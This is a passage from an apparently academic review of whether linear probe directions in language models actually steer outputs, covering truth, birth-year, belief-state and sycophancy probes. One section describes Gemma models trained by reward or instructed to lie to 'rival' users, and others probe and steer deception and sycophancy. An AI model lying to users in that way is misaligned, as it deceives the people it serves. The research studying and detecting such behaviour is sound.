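| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
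| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction learned from statements about cities and their negations changed answers about Spanish vocabulary almost completely, with a sum of 1.82. The logistic regression direction learned from the city statements alone barely changed them. Since the mass-mean direction controlled answers on an unrelated subject, facts about cities can't explain its effect.

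### Why equally accurate probes steer so differently

Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates the two classes, which may not be the direction in which they differ on average. Suppose truth adds +1 or −1 along a = (1, 0), and some unrelated feature of the statement adds a varying amount along b = (0.8, 0.6). The unrelated feature averages out, so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0). The best separating direction is w = (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to b. A probe along w makes no mistakes because its output depends only on truth.

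Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it once would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. The mass-mean edit is then (2, 0). The average difference along w is 1.2, so the regression edit is 1.2w, or (0.72, −0.96). Although each edit covers the full average difference by its own probe's measure, the mass-mean edit shifts the input to a later layer that reads along a by 2, while the regression edit shifts it by 0.72, or 36 per cent as much.

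The mass-mean edit moves a later layer's reading by the average gap between true and false statements, whichever direction the layer reads along, at least on data like those used for fitting. The regression edit guarantees this only for a layer that reads along w. (Regression probes for other variables have the same problem, and the next section gives the general theory.) However, the mass-mean edit also carries over every average difference between the two classes, including those unrelated to truth.

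*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits a probe for refusals. Fitting the probe on activations from just before the final normalisation, instead of just after, gave the same accuracy but half the effect on the output.

In the 70B model, the gap between the methods mostly disappears. The regression direction from cities scores .55 for turning false into true and .99 for turning true into false, against .58 and .89 for mass-mean. Mass-mean remains better at turning false into true for every training set, but regression is slightly better at turning true into false for both sets of city statements. The gap may shrink because truth overlaps less with other features in the larger model, which would bring the two directions closer together, but this can't be confirmed from the NIEs alone.

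Patching showed that the 70B model gathers information over the full stop for statements about cities, but not for translations. Yet the edits on translations changed the model's answer to FALSE for almost every true statement. These edits may have put a truth value where the model does not normally keep one for such sentences. If so, they are better evidence that the direction can steer the model than that the model relies on it.

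### What the opposite statements contribute

The two pairs of training sets allow a rough test of which part of a direction steers the model. Any direction found from affirmative statements has a part shared with the opposite statements and a part that reverses between them. Pooling the two sets in a pair keeps the shared part and removes the part that reverses.

For cities in the 13B model, removing the reversing part slightly improved the mass-mean edit, from .77 to .85 and from .90 to .97. This favours the re-chosen variable. The test statements were all affirmative, so if the answers depended mainly on close association, removing it from the edit should have weakened the effect.

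For number comparisons, the same step cut the scores from .71 to .26 and from .79 to .53. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising, since the pooled probe classified translations more accurately. In their plots of the 13B model's activations, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite directions. Pooling them therefore cancels most of the average difference and leaves a short vector, which may explain the lower scores. In the 70B model, the two kinds of statements separate along a common direction, and pooling hardly changed the scores.

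Under this explanation, however, most of the steering by the original "larger than" direction came from the part that reverses for "smaller than", because the shared part was present in both edits. The reversing part cannot represent truth, yet it moved answers about Spanish words a long way.

### Likely text as a control

Marks and Tegmark used a control to check whether their directions represented plausible text instead of true statements. They had a smaller LLaMA model write passages that made no factual claim, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They then fitted probes to tell the two kinds of ending apart. As they had hoped, these probes failed as truth classifiers, doing worse than chance on some truth datasets where the false statements are the more probable text.

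The mass-mean direction from likely text worked as an edit in the 13B model, scoring .70 at turning false into true and .54 at turning true into false. These scores are better than those of every logistic regression direction fitted on true and false statements. Compared with the pooled mass-mean direction from number comparisons, it was far better at turning false into true (.70 against .26) and about equal at turning true into false (.54 against .53). Its two scores sum to 1.24, which is too high for an edit that only erased the difference between true and false statements.

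Marks and Tegmark call the control "a surprisingly good baseline", though weaker than edits with truth probes. They point out that truth and probability are very strongly correlated on the test statements. Across the Spanish translations, truth correlates at .95 with the log probability that the 70B model gives the statement. An edit that made a translation seem more probable could therefore make the model more likely to answer TRUE. They still list the strength of this control among their unanswered questions.

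Their explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the main result. If probability can stand in for truth on these statements, a truth direction could succeed on them by changing either one. The best truth direction exceeds the control by .15 from false to true and by .43 from true to false, and only this excess is evidence for truth over probability. Even the excess could partly reflect the lengths of the vectors, since each edit uses the average gap in its own training data. Random vectors of matching length would show how much effect an edit of a given size has by itself.

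Negated translations would distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction much better, because the two should push the answers in opposite ways. Truth and probability have a correlation of −.89 in these statements. For example, "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'" is false but contains a probable pairing. Marks and Tegmark used negated translations to test the probes' accuracy, but all their NIEs are for affirmative translations.

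The control does less well in the 70B model, scoring .68 from false to true but only .27 from true to false, while the corresponding truth direction scores .81 and .95. The larger model therefore provides better evidence that the edit changes something other than probability. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the results from neither model can distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all the statements are uncontroversial.

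### A replication, and the size of the push

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated the strongest 13B result with new software. They fitted on cities and their negations, tested on translations, and obtained .88 and .98, compared with the original .85 and .97. The finding is therefore not an accident of one implementation. But it still covers only one model and one set of test statements, so the replication doesn't help answer the question about probability.

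They took the direction from layer 14 and added it at two positions in each of layers 8 to 14. The additions accumulate, so by layer 14 the activation may have moved by up to seven times the average gap between true and false statements. Scaling the direction to that average gap therefore doesn't keep the whole edit to that size. Marks and Tegmark likewise edited every activation in their middle group, so their edit has the same weakness, as do the Othello edits that added a vector at every layer.

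Doses are hard to compare across probes, since *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single fixed dose had effects of very different sizes for different truth probes. The paper also measures how much more an edit shifts the probability of correct tokens than of random ones, which helps because general damage should affect both. The study of refusals found another warning sign, which is that pushing either way along a direction for correct answers had about the same effect. The few successes therefore depended on the size of the push and not on what the direction represented.

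### How context rotates the directions

Text placed before a statement can change the direction that separates true from false. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) gave four models a statement, either alone or with a passage about it, and instructed them to support or refute it. They subtracted the activation for the false answer from the activation for the true one, then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without the passage. The two vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and much closer in direction in middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

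This angle may have little to do with truth specifically. Adding the passage doesn't change whether a statement's true answer is the supporting or the refuting one, so the truth label only sets the sign of both vectors. Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so randomly relabelling the statements would give exactly the same angles. The angles could just as well reflect how context changes the difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

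For steering, Adarsh and colleagues averaged over many statements, so the labels do matter here. At the best layer and strength they tried, the edits switched nearly every answer in three of the models. In Qwen, the edits switched between 11 and 100 per cent of answers when a passage was present. Choosing the best layer and strength afterwards inflates these rates. The researchers also steered prompts with and without passages separately, so the results don't show how well a direction from one setting works in the other.

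Marks and Tegmark fitted their directions on bare statements, then made the edits in prompts that began with labelled examples. The edits still had an NIE of .97, which is some evidence that the examples did not rotate the truth direction far. But large edits can work even when the direction is considerably misaligned, as they did with directions borrowed between Othello variants.

### A truth bit that small edits do not move

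In the TRUE/FALSE prompt, the correct answer always matches the truth of the statement, so an edit that changed only the planned answer would look the same as one that changed the model's estimate of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the correct answer can differ from the truth. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes on every trial.

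For an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on trials with allies cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a Gemma model trained by reward to lie to rivals. On trials with rivals, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random 1 above a random 0) was 0.006 at the final layer, so it almost always ranked 0s above 1s. Probes fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations. As with negated statements, fitting on more varied data identified the intended variable.

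The direction from the better probe was less effective as an edit. Jayabahu added this direction at layer 32 of 42. At strengths up to 8.6 per cent of the typical activation length, none of 1,000 lies to rivals became truthful, and even at 1.35 times the typical length, at most two did. A second Gemma model, which had only been instructed to lie, answered about a fifth of rivals truthfully before any edit, and small edits barely changed that rate.

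Larger edits did change the instructed model's answers. When the secret bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 37 to 52 per cent as Jayabahu varied the push along the better truth direction. For the direction fitted only on allies, the share ranged from 16 to 93 per cent. Both directions came from logistic regression, so the weak effect could be another case of an accurate regression probe that steers poorly. The sizes of the edits are also not directly comparable with those of Marks and Tegmark, since a small fraction of the activation's length may be larger or smaller than the ordinary gap between a 0 and a 1.

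The sign of the effect is more revealing than its size. If the later layers read the secret bit and reversed it for rivals, pushing the bit towards 1 should make the model answer 0 more often. The instructed model instead answered 1 more often. At layer 24, a strong enough push along either direction made it answer 1 every time, whatever the secret bit was. The push seems to control the answer, but Jayabahu holds that adding the same push on every trial cannot identify the feature behind the change. One possible explanation is that the model has already reversed the bit by these layers, so that a probe can still read the truth there but only the answer has much influence on later computation.

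Removing the direction was also inconclusive, because the model behaved as before but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what was left. The theorem by Belrose and colleagues explains how this can happen, since projecting out a regression direction usually leaves the average activations for 0 and 1 different. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses removal differently, predicting that taking the truth coordinate out of true statements will change "Yes" to "No". This prediction assumes that a coordinate of zero lies on the false side, which is not guaranteed.

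Patching the whole state at the answer position did flip every answer in Jayabahu's game, so the later layers use something stored there. But the patch replaces the truth, the user's role and the planned answer all at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. For Marks and Tegmark's directions, it would help to use a prompt whose labelled examples answer FALSE after true statements and TRUE after false ones. Editing truth should then push the answer the opposite way from before, while editing the answer should push it the same way. Their directions came from bare statements with no question to answer, which counts in their favour.

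## Probe directions that decode a variable but do not move the output

An edit along a probe direction can fail because the network does not use the variable, or because it reads the variable along a direction that the probe did not find. The second reason probably explains why edits along logistic regression probes for truth had weak effects, since mass-mean directions fitted on the same statements steered the model much better. But a failed edit counts against the probe only if researchers already know that some other direction works. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested probes on two networks for which such a direction was known. In both, editing along the probe that decoded best had almost no effect on the output.

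### Birth years and hidden states

The first network is Llama-2-7B, and the variable is a person's year of birth. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already shown that editing activations can change the birth years that Llama 2 models give. They used partial least squares, which finds directions along which activations vary with the target. Moving the 13-billion-parameter model's activations progressively further along one such direction changed its answer for Karl Popper from 1902 to 1929, then 1957, and eventually 2012.

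Emneby and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model 8,000 names, each followed by "was born in 19", so that the next token gives the decade. They recorded the expected decade, which is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. In each interchange, they replaced one person's coordinate along the candidate direction with another person's, at the last token of the name in layer 8. The correct output is then the second person's decade, and the intervention loss is the average squared distance between the expected decade and this correct output. For example, if the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, the correct output is 8, and an interchange that moves the expected decade from 2.3 to 5 lowers the squared error from about 32 to 9.

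The second network is a small transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained for *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Its training data came from a hidden Markov model, a process that here moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three letters at each step. The transformer receives only the letters, so the best it can do is track the probability of each state. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities the belief. In the version used here, the process stays in its current state 90 per cent of the time, and each state emits its own letter 85 per cent of the time. If the belief assigns all probability to one state, the correct prediction is therefore about 77 per cent for that state's letter and 11 per cent for each of the others.

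Shai and colleagues recovered the beliefs from the residual stream by linear regression, but they did not test the directions with edits. Emneby and colleagues ran that test at the network's final normalisation step. They made the smallest change to the activation that moves the probe's reading to a new belief, then compared the network's prediction with the correct one for that belief.

### The best decoder had no effect

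They fitted directions in three ways. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error of the probe's predictions. Ridge regression minimises the same error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. DAS trains the direction to lower the intervention loss, without using decoding error. For the Markov model, each method gives a plane instead of a single direction because the three probabilities sum to one.

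| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Markov model | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Markov model | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
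| Markov model | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |

In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, the least-squares probe accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in birth years among the people it was fitted on, but its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as the null baseline. Ridge regression and DAS roughly halve the loss. The typical miss, which is the square root of the loss, falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS, so even these edits give only partial control. Some of the remaining error arises because the model gets some birth years wrong even without an edit. The DAS direction gives the most control but accounts for only 31 per cent of the variation in birth years.

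In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always within 3 degrees of a right angle. The least-squares direction is therefore only slightly closer to the DAS direction than a random direction would be, while an angle of 26.3 degrees is very close. This agreement is more informative than the low loss for DAS, because Emneby and colleagues fitted each ridge probe only to predict birth years, whereas DAS was trained on that loss. DAS can also inflate the effect of an edit in ways that the next section describes.

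The direction may not be specific to birth years. When Heinzerling and Inui edited one numeric property in Llama-2-7B, the size of the edit had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with that property and 0.53 with properties they had not meant to change. They suggest that the model may use some directions for small and large numbers in general. An edit along such a direction could still shift the decade.

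### Why least squares favours quiet directions

The cause shows up when one looks at the weights along the principal components of the activations. These are directions at right angles to one another, chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The fit then splits into a separate problem for each component. Let z be the coordinate along one component and f the target, both shifted to average zero. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

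Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between z and f, the variance is of z, and n is the number of examples. When λ = 0, this is the least-squares weight.

Suppose a low-variance component has a covariance of 0.001 with the target and a variance of 0.0001, while a high-variance component has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4. Least squares gives the low-variance component a weight of 10 and the high-variance one 0.25, so the probe direction lies within 1.5 degrees of the low-variance component. With a ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.24, and the direction lies within 2.5 degrees of the high-variance component. If the target has a variance of 1, the low-variance component accounts for 1 per cent of its variation and the high-variance one for 25 per cent. The penalty thus turns the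 probe by about 86 degrees but reduces the explained variation by only about one percentage point.

If later layers read the loud component, an interchange along the least-squares direction will typically change their input by less than a thousandth of the difference between the two runs. The edit will then have almost no effect, even if the network uses the variable heavily.

The small covariance can be due to chance. In a sample of n examples, a component unrelated to the target still has a covariance with it of about σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z is the component's standard deviation and σ_f is the target's. Dividing by the component's variance gives a weight of about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows as σ_z shrinks. In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had covariances within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put about 11 outside that range, so most of the other 120 probably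 carry information about birth years.

Chance cannot explain the small covariances in the Markov model, because Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe on every possible sequence of up to eight letters, each weighted by its probability. They leave the source of these covariances open. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ has 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight, and a variance that small may be little more than rounding error in the network's arithmetic.

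Too large a penalty also raises the intervention loss, which in Llama-2-7B fell as λ rose to 10,000 and then increased. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone, which for a two-class variable gives the mass-mean direction. One possible reason for the increase in loss is that chance covariances are largest along the components with the highest variance. The top component has a variance of 25,570, so its chance covariance with the birth years is about 1.8. At λ = 10,000, dividing by the variance still makes its weight tiny, but with a much larger penalty, the variance would no longer shrink its weight relative to the others. The best ridge direction has a variance of only 3.83, so ridge regression did not succeed simply by choosing the direction with the most variance.

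### What held-out accuracy misses

In Llama-2-7B, testing on held-out names shows that the least-squares probe overfits. When fitted on 80 per cent of the names, it had a loss of 0.05 on those and 0.38 on the rest, while the loss for ridge rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. With the same split on the Markov model, the least-squares probe did better than ridge on held-out sequences, with a loss of 0.00043 against 0.0049, but its direction still did not move the output. Choosing the probe with the lower held-out loss there would have selected the one that does not steer the model.

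More data might remove the warning in Llama too. Given losses of 0.05 and 0.38, the standard least-squares formulas predict that a probe fitted on unlimited data would have a loss of about 0.14, half that of the ridge probe. Nobody has tested whether such a probe would steer the model.

Both kinds of edit also keep the push along a quiet direction small. In the Markov model, a tiny change in the activation is enough to change the belief decoded by a probe with huge weights. In Llama, the activations for two people typically differ by about 0.2 along the least-squares direction, compared with 2.8 along the ridge direction. A much larger push might work. The least-squares and DAS directions have a cosine of about 0.09, so if later layers read along the DAS direction, a push of 31 along the least-squares direction would have the effect of an ordinary change. That push is more than 200 times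 the usual spread along the least-squares direction, but some of the edits on Othello-GPT were that large, and the least-squares probe could have passed the test with edits of that size.

An inert direction might also hide a useful one if several components affected the output only in combination. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search within the components that least squares weighted most heavily, and found no direction that worked. The seven components searched for the Markov model hold over 99.9 per cent of the squared weight, but the 100 searched for Llama hold only 34.8 per cent, so the check is much less complete for Llama.

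### How far the explanation extends

Llama-2-7B is the only language model in the experiment. The Markov model adds a case with exact answers, but the edit there comes so late that only the conversion into letter probabilities follows it. The edit therefore shows which directions that conversion uses, but not how the network tracks its beliefs.

The choice of penalty is a more serious limit. Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, so the ridge probe succeeded partly because it was selected for success. With so few candidates, selection alone could hardly produce a direction only 26 degrees from the DAS direction in 4,096 dimensions. But researchers usually choose λ by held-out accuracy, and Emneby and colleagues do not report how well a probe chosen that way would steer. Their formula shows why least squares tends to fail,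 but it does not guarantee that ridge regression finds the direction the network uses.

The theory covers only regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes classify. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) describes a related problem in brain recordings. A decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal if that channel helps cancel noise in others. The same thing happens in the truth example in the previous section, where the best separating direction was at right angles to an unrelated feature. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations corrects for this and gives the probe's activation pattern. For a least-squares probe with two classes, this recovers the mass-mean direction exactly.

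In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) fitted 150 penalised logistic probes to activations from models' written reasoning. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a prompt for a direct answer would make that answer correct. The activation patterns had a median cosine of 0.99 with the mass-mean directions, but the probe weights had median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 with the patterns in the two models. The weights and patterns therefore point in different directions, but Mehrafarin and Konstas did not test whether steering with the weights would fail.

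Joshi and colleagues point out that many probes with different directions can reach the same accuracy. In a small test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026, *Decodability is Not Causality*) varied the penalty on a logistic probe for the model's answers about factual statements. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent. They used a dictionary of features, described below, to find the 30 with the largest weights in each probe. About 23 of the unpenalised probe's 30 features remained in the list under a weak penalty, and about 4 remained under the strongest.

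An edit can also fail simply because the probe was not very good. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports three attempts to reduce how often models flip their answers by removing a direction. Removing directions with separation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although 0.632 was well above chance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Each direction came from a different model, so the higher score may not be the reason for the larger effect.

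### Features that only the probe uses

In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues started from a direction that does affect the output and investigated which parts of it are responsible. The direction is the general truth direction t_G of Bürger and colleagues, fitted at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They decomposed it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active features. Each of its 16,384 features has a fixed direction.

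Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matches the probe's, and then by how much a small change in each would alter the gap between the scores for "True" and "False". The rankings had a correlation of only 0.10, and their top 100 features had 12 in common, against 0.6 expected by chance. They then subtracted sets of features from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped.

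| What they removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 | – |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 features highest in the sensitivity ranking | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

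Removing features high in both rankings flipped twice as many answers as removing those best aligned with the probe, though it changed the probe's reading much less. Removing 54 of these shared features flipped 27 per cent of answers, while removing features high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6 per cent. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent.

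The 16 features in the table's second row complicate their conclusion. They chose these features using the probe's weights and the features' activity, without using the model's output, and removing them had almost as much effect as removing the whole direction. So the probe did contain the information needed to find features that matter. The ranking by alignment missed them because it ignores how active each feature is, and even a weight of 10 contributes little when its coordinate varies by only 0.01.

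The flips also provide little evidence about truth. Before any edit, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" and only 4 answers from "False" to "True". As with any removal, there is no correct output to compare the result with, and the edit may have just weakened a general tendency to answer "True".

### Directions that read well and directions that steer well

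Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probing and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted mass-mean and logistic directions for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Some probes averaged over all the relevant tokens, while an attention probe learned which tokens to weight most.

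To test steering, they asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and measured the NIE on its YES or NO answer. They edited five neighbouring layers and scaled each direction as Marks and Tegmark did, so that a strength of 1 equals the average gap between transcripts without and with the behaviour. The table gives results for edits at strength 2 on data unlike the training data.

| Behaviour | AUROC, mass-mean | AUROC, logistic | AUROC, attention | NIE, mass-mean | NIE, logistic | NIE, attention |
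|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | .654 | .706 | .657 | .35 | .04 | .21 |
| High stakes | .737 | .774 | .755 | 1.34 | .32 | .68 |
| Sycophancy | .802 | .825 | .861 | no steady trend | within .07 of zero | .77 |

For the first two behaviours, the logistic direction decodes best and the mass-mean direction steers best. Bajwa and Poesio report that the pattern reverses for sycophancy, where a mass-mean probe on the last token decoded best (.879) and the attention direction steered best. The reversal may come from the choice of tokens. Among probes that average over tokens, logistic regression decodes sycophancy slightly better than mass-mean, as it does the other behaviours. The sycophantic and honest replies differ mainly in their last word, so averaging dilutes the difference. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token direction.

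They also chose the layers to edit by finding where mass-mean steered best, which gives mass-mean some advantage. But their logistic probes were trained with a penalty and still mostly steered poorly, so a penalty chosen without checking its effect on edits is evidently not enough to make a probe steer well.

An edit can also change the model's judgement of a transcript but have little effect on what the model writes. On the high-stakes conversations, the mass-mean edit had an NIE of 1.34 on the model's judgement, but another language model's rating of how seriously the replies treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Whether a direction passes an intervention test can therefore depend on which output the researcher measures.

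Steering can also fail because of the choice of layer. Bajwa and Poesio decoded high stakes best at layer 20 but steered it best at layers 6 to 10. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar gap in multimodal models and suggests that edits work best before the model's choice of token is settled. In contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that some concepts were present in the middle layers of Gemma and OLMo models but could be steered only in later layers, where the model's output weights could decode them.

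A variable can be easiest to decode where no edit could change the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers trained to count objects. Probes decoded the count accurately from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. If the network takes its answer from a separate summary position, as many vision transformers do, final-layer activations at the objects' positions cannot affect the output. In the middle layers, the count was harder to decode at those positions, but replacing the activations there strongly affected the answer.

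## Edits that work by routes the network does not normally use

An edit can also change the output as the variable implies even when the network does not normally carry the variable along the edited direction, or does not normally use it at that location. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an interchange along a single direction can have this result, which they call an interpretability illusion.

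### Half ignored, half unused

The misleading direction is a mixture of two others, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected and dormant. The activation changes with the input along the disconnected direction, but the change doesn't affect later layers. Later layers would respond to a change along the dormant direction, but the input never causes one. An interchange along either direction alone therefore has no effect.

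An interchange along one direction can change the output even when patching the whole state does not. Suppose a change of input moves a two-dimensional activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the output has gradient w = (0, 1), so it rises with the second coordinate and does not depend on the first. Whole-state patching adds (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Along d = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between Δ and w, the two runs differ by d·Δ ≈ 0.71. An interchange along d therefore adds 0.71d ≈ (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises by 0.5 because the edit gives the second coordinate a value that neither run produced.

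Probing would not expose the problem, because the two inputs also differ along d, so a probe that reads along d can tell them apart perfectly. The direction d therefore passes both the accuracy test and the intervention test, although nothing the network normally does at this place affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick out the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task.

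Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a name-order direction inside that MLP. A matrix converts the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space have no effect on the rest of the network. The edits used values from the same sentence with the names in the opposite order, so they should make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference between the two names' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities). A reduction of 100 per cent means that the model has no preference on average.

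| What the edit replaced | Fall in preference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Editing the MLP's hidden activation along the learned direction takes the model almost halfway to a tie between the right and wrong answers, while replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting does not explain this, because the test sentences used new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything this MLP learned.

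Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream faithful to the model's computation. It keeps most of its effect after removal of the part that the later name-picking heads don't use, and it has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' attention. For this reason, they recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

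### The reply from DAS's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test which removes a direction's disconnected part can reject good explanations, and they show this on a toy network from the original paper.

The toy network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as the true direction, since the third entry carries the signal, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one. If x is 1 and the other run's input is 5, an interchange along either direction changes the output from 1 to 5.

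The part of a vector at right angles to the output weights (0, 2, 1) has no effect on the output, and this part makes up much of (0, 0, 1). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange with this shorter vector raises the output only to 1.8, so the true direction loses 80 per cent of its effect and fails the test.

This result depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they expect an even larger loss. In the toy network, however, rescaling restores the full effect, returning the output to 5. The illusory direction also recovers its full effect, because its remaining part points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the true one. So the objection still holds for the toy network, where neither version of the test identifies the right direction.

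Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a direction capturing real variation will usually have a part that later layers do not use, because the directions along which inputs vary need not match the directions those layers use. They see this as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations, which a good method should be able to discover.

They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak because the direction in the MLP switches only 4.2 per cent of answers. They warn that the preference measure can exaggerate small effects. If an edit lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure falls by about 50 per cent although the answer stays the same. This warning is fair, but GPT-2 is usually far from a tie. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7 per cent fall in that difference lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov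 and colleagues add that several components often share a task, so three effects of this size would switch the answer.

Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that make a larger GPT-2 model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but they fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may only return the other run's answer, and would probably not work on any other pair.

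None of this affects the result of −8 per cent, which comes from copying the whole hidden activation, without training or splitting directions. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The two sides therefore largely agree about what this MLP does in ordinary runs, but disagree about whether a direction there that can still be edited to change the output is an illusion or evidence of what Wu and colleagues call "latent causal structure". On either view, it is wrong to claim that the network relies on the variable at that place.

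### When a part moves the output more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this comparison as a general reference. Patching the whole activation leaves nothing out and involves no learned choices, so if patching a learned direction has a larger effect, the excess needs an explanation.

To first order, which means treating the output as linear in the edited activation, an interchange along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

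e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the whole-state effect only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way. In the two-dimensional example, the halfway direction contributes +1/2 and the direction perpendicular to it, (1, −1)/√2, contributes −1/2.

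This also happens, in a milder form, when the network does use the variable. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), whole-state patching and an interchange along Δ both have an effect of 1. An interchange along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and one along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction does not isolate the variable better despite its larger effect, because the input moves the activation only along Δ.

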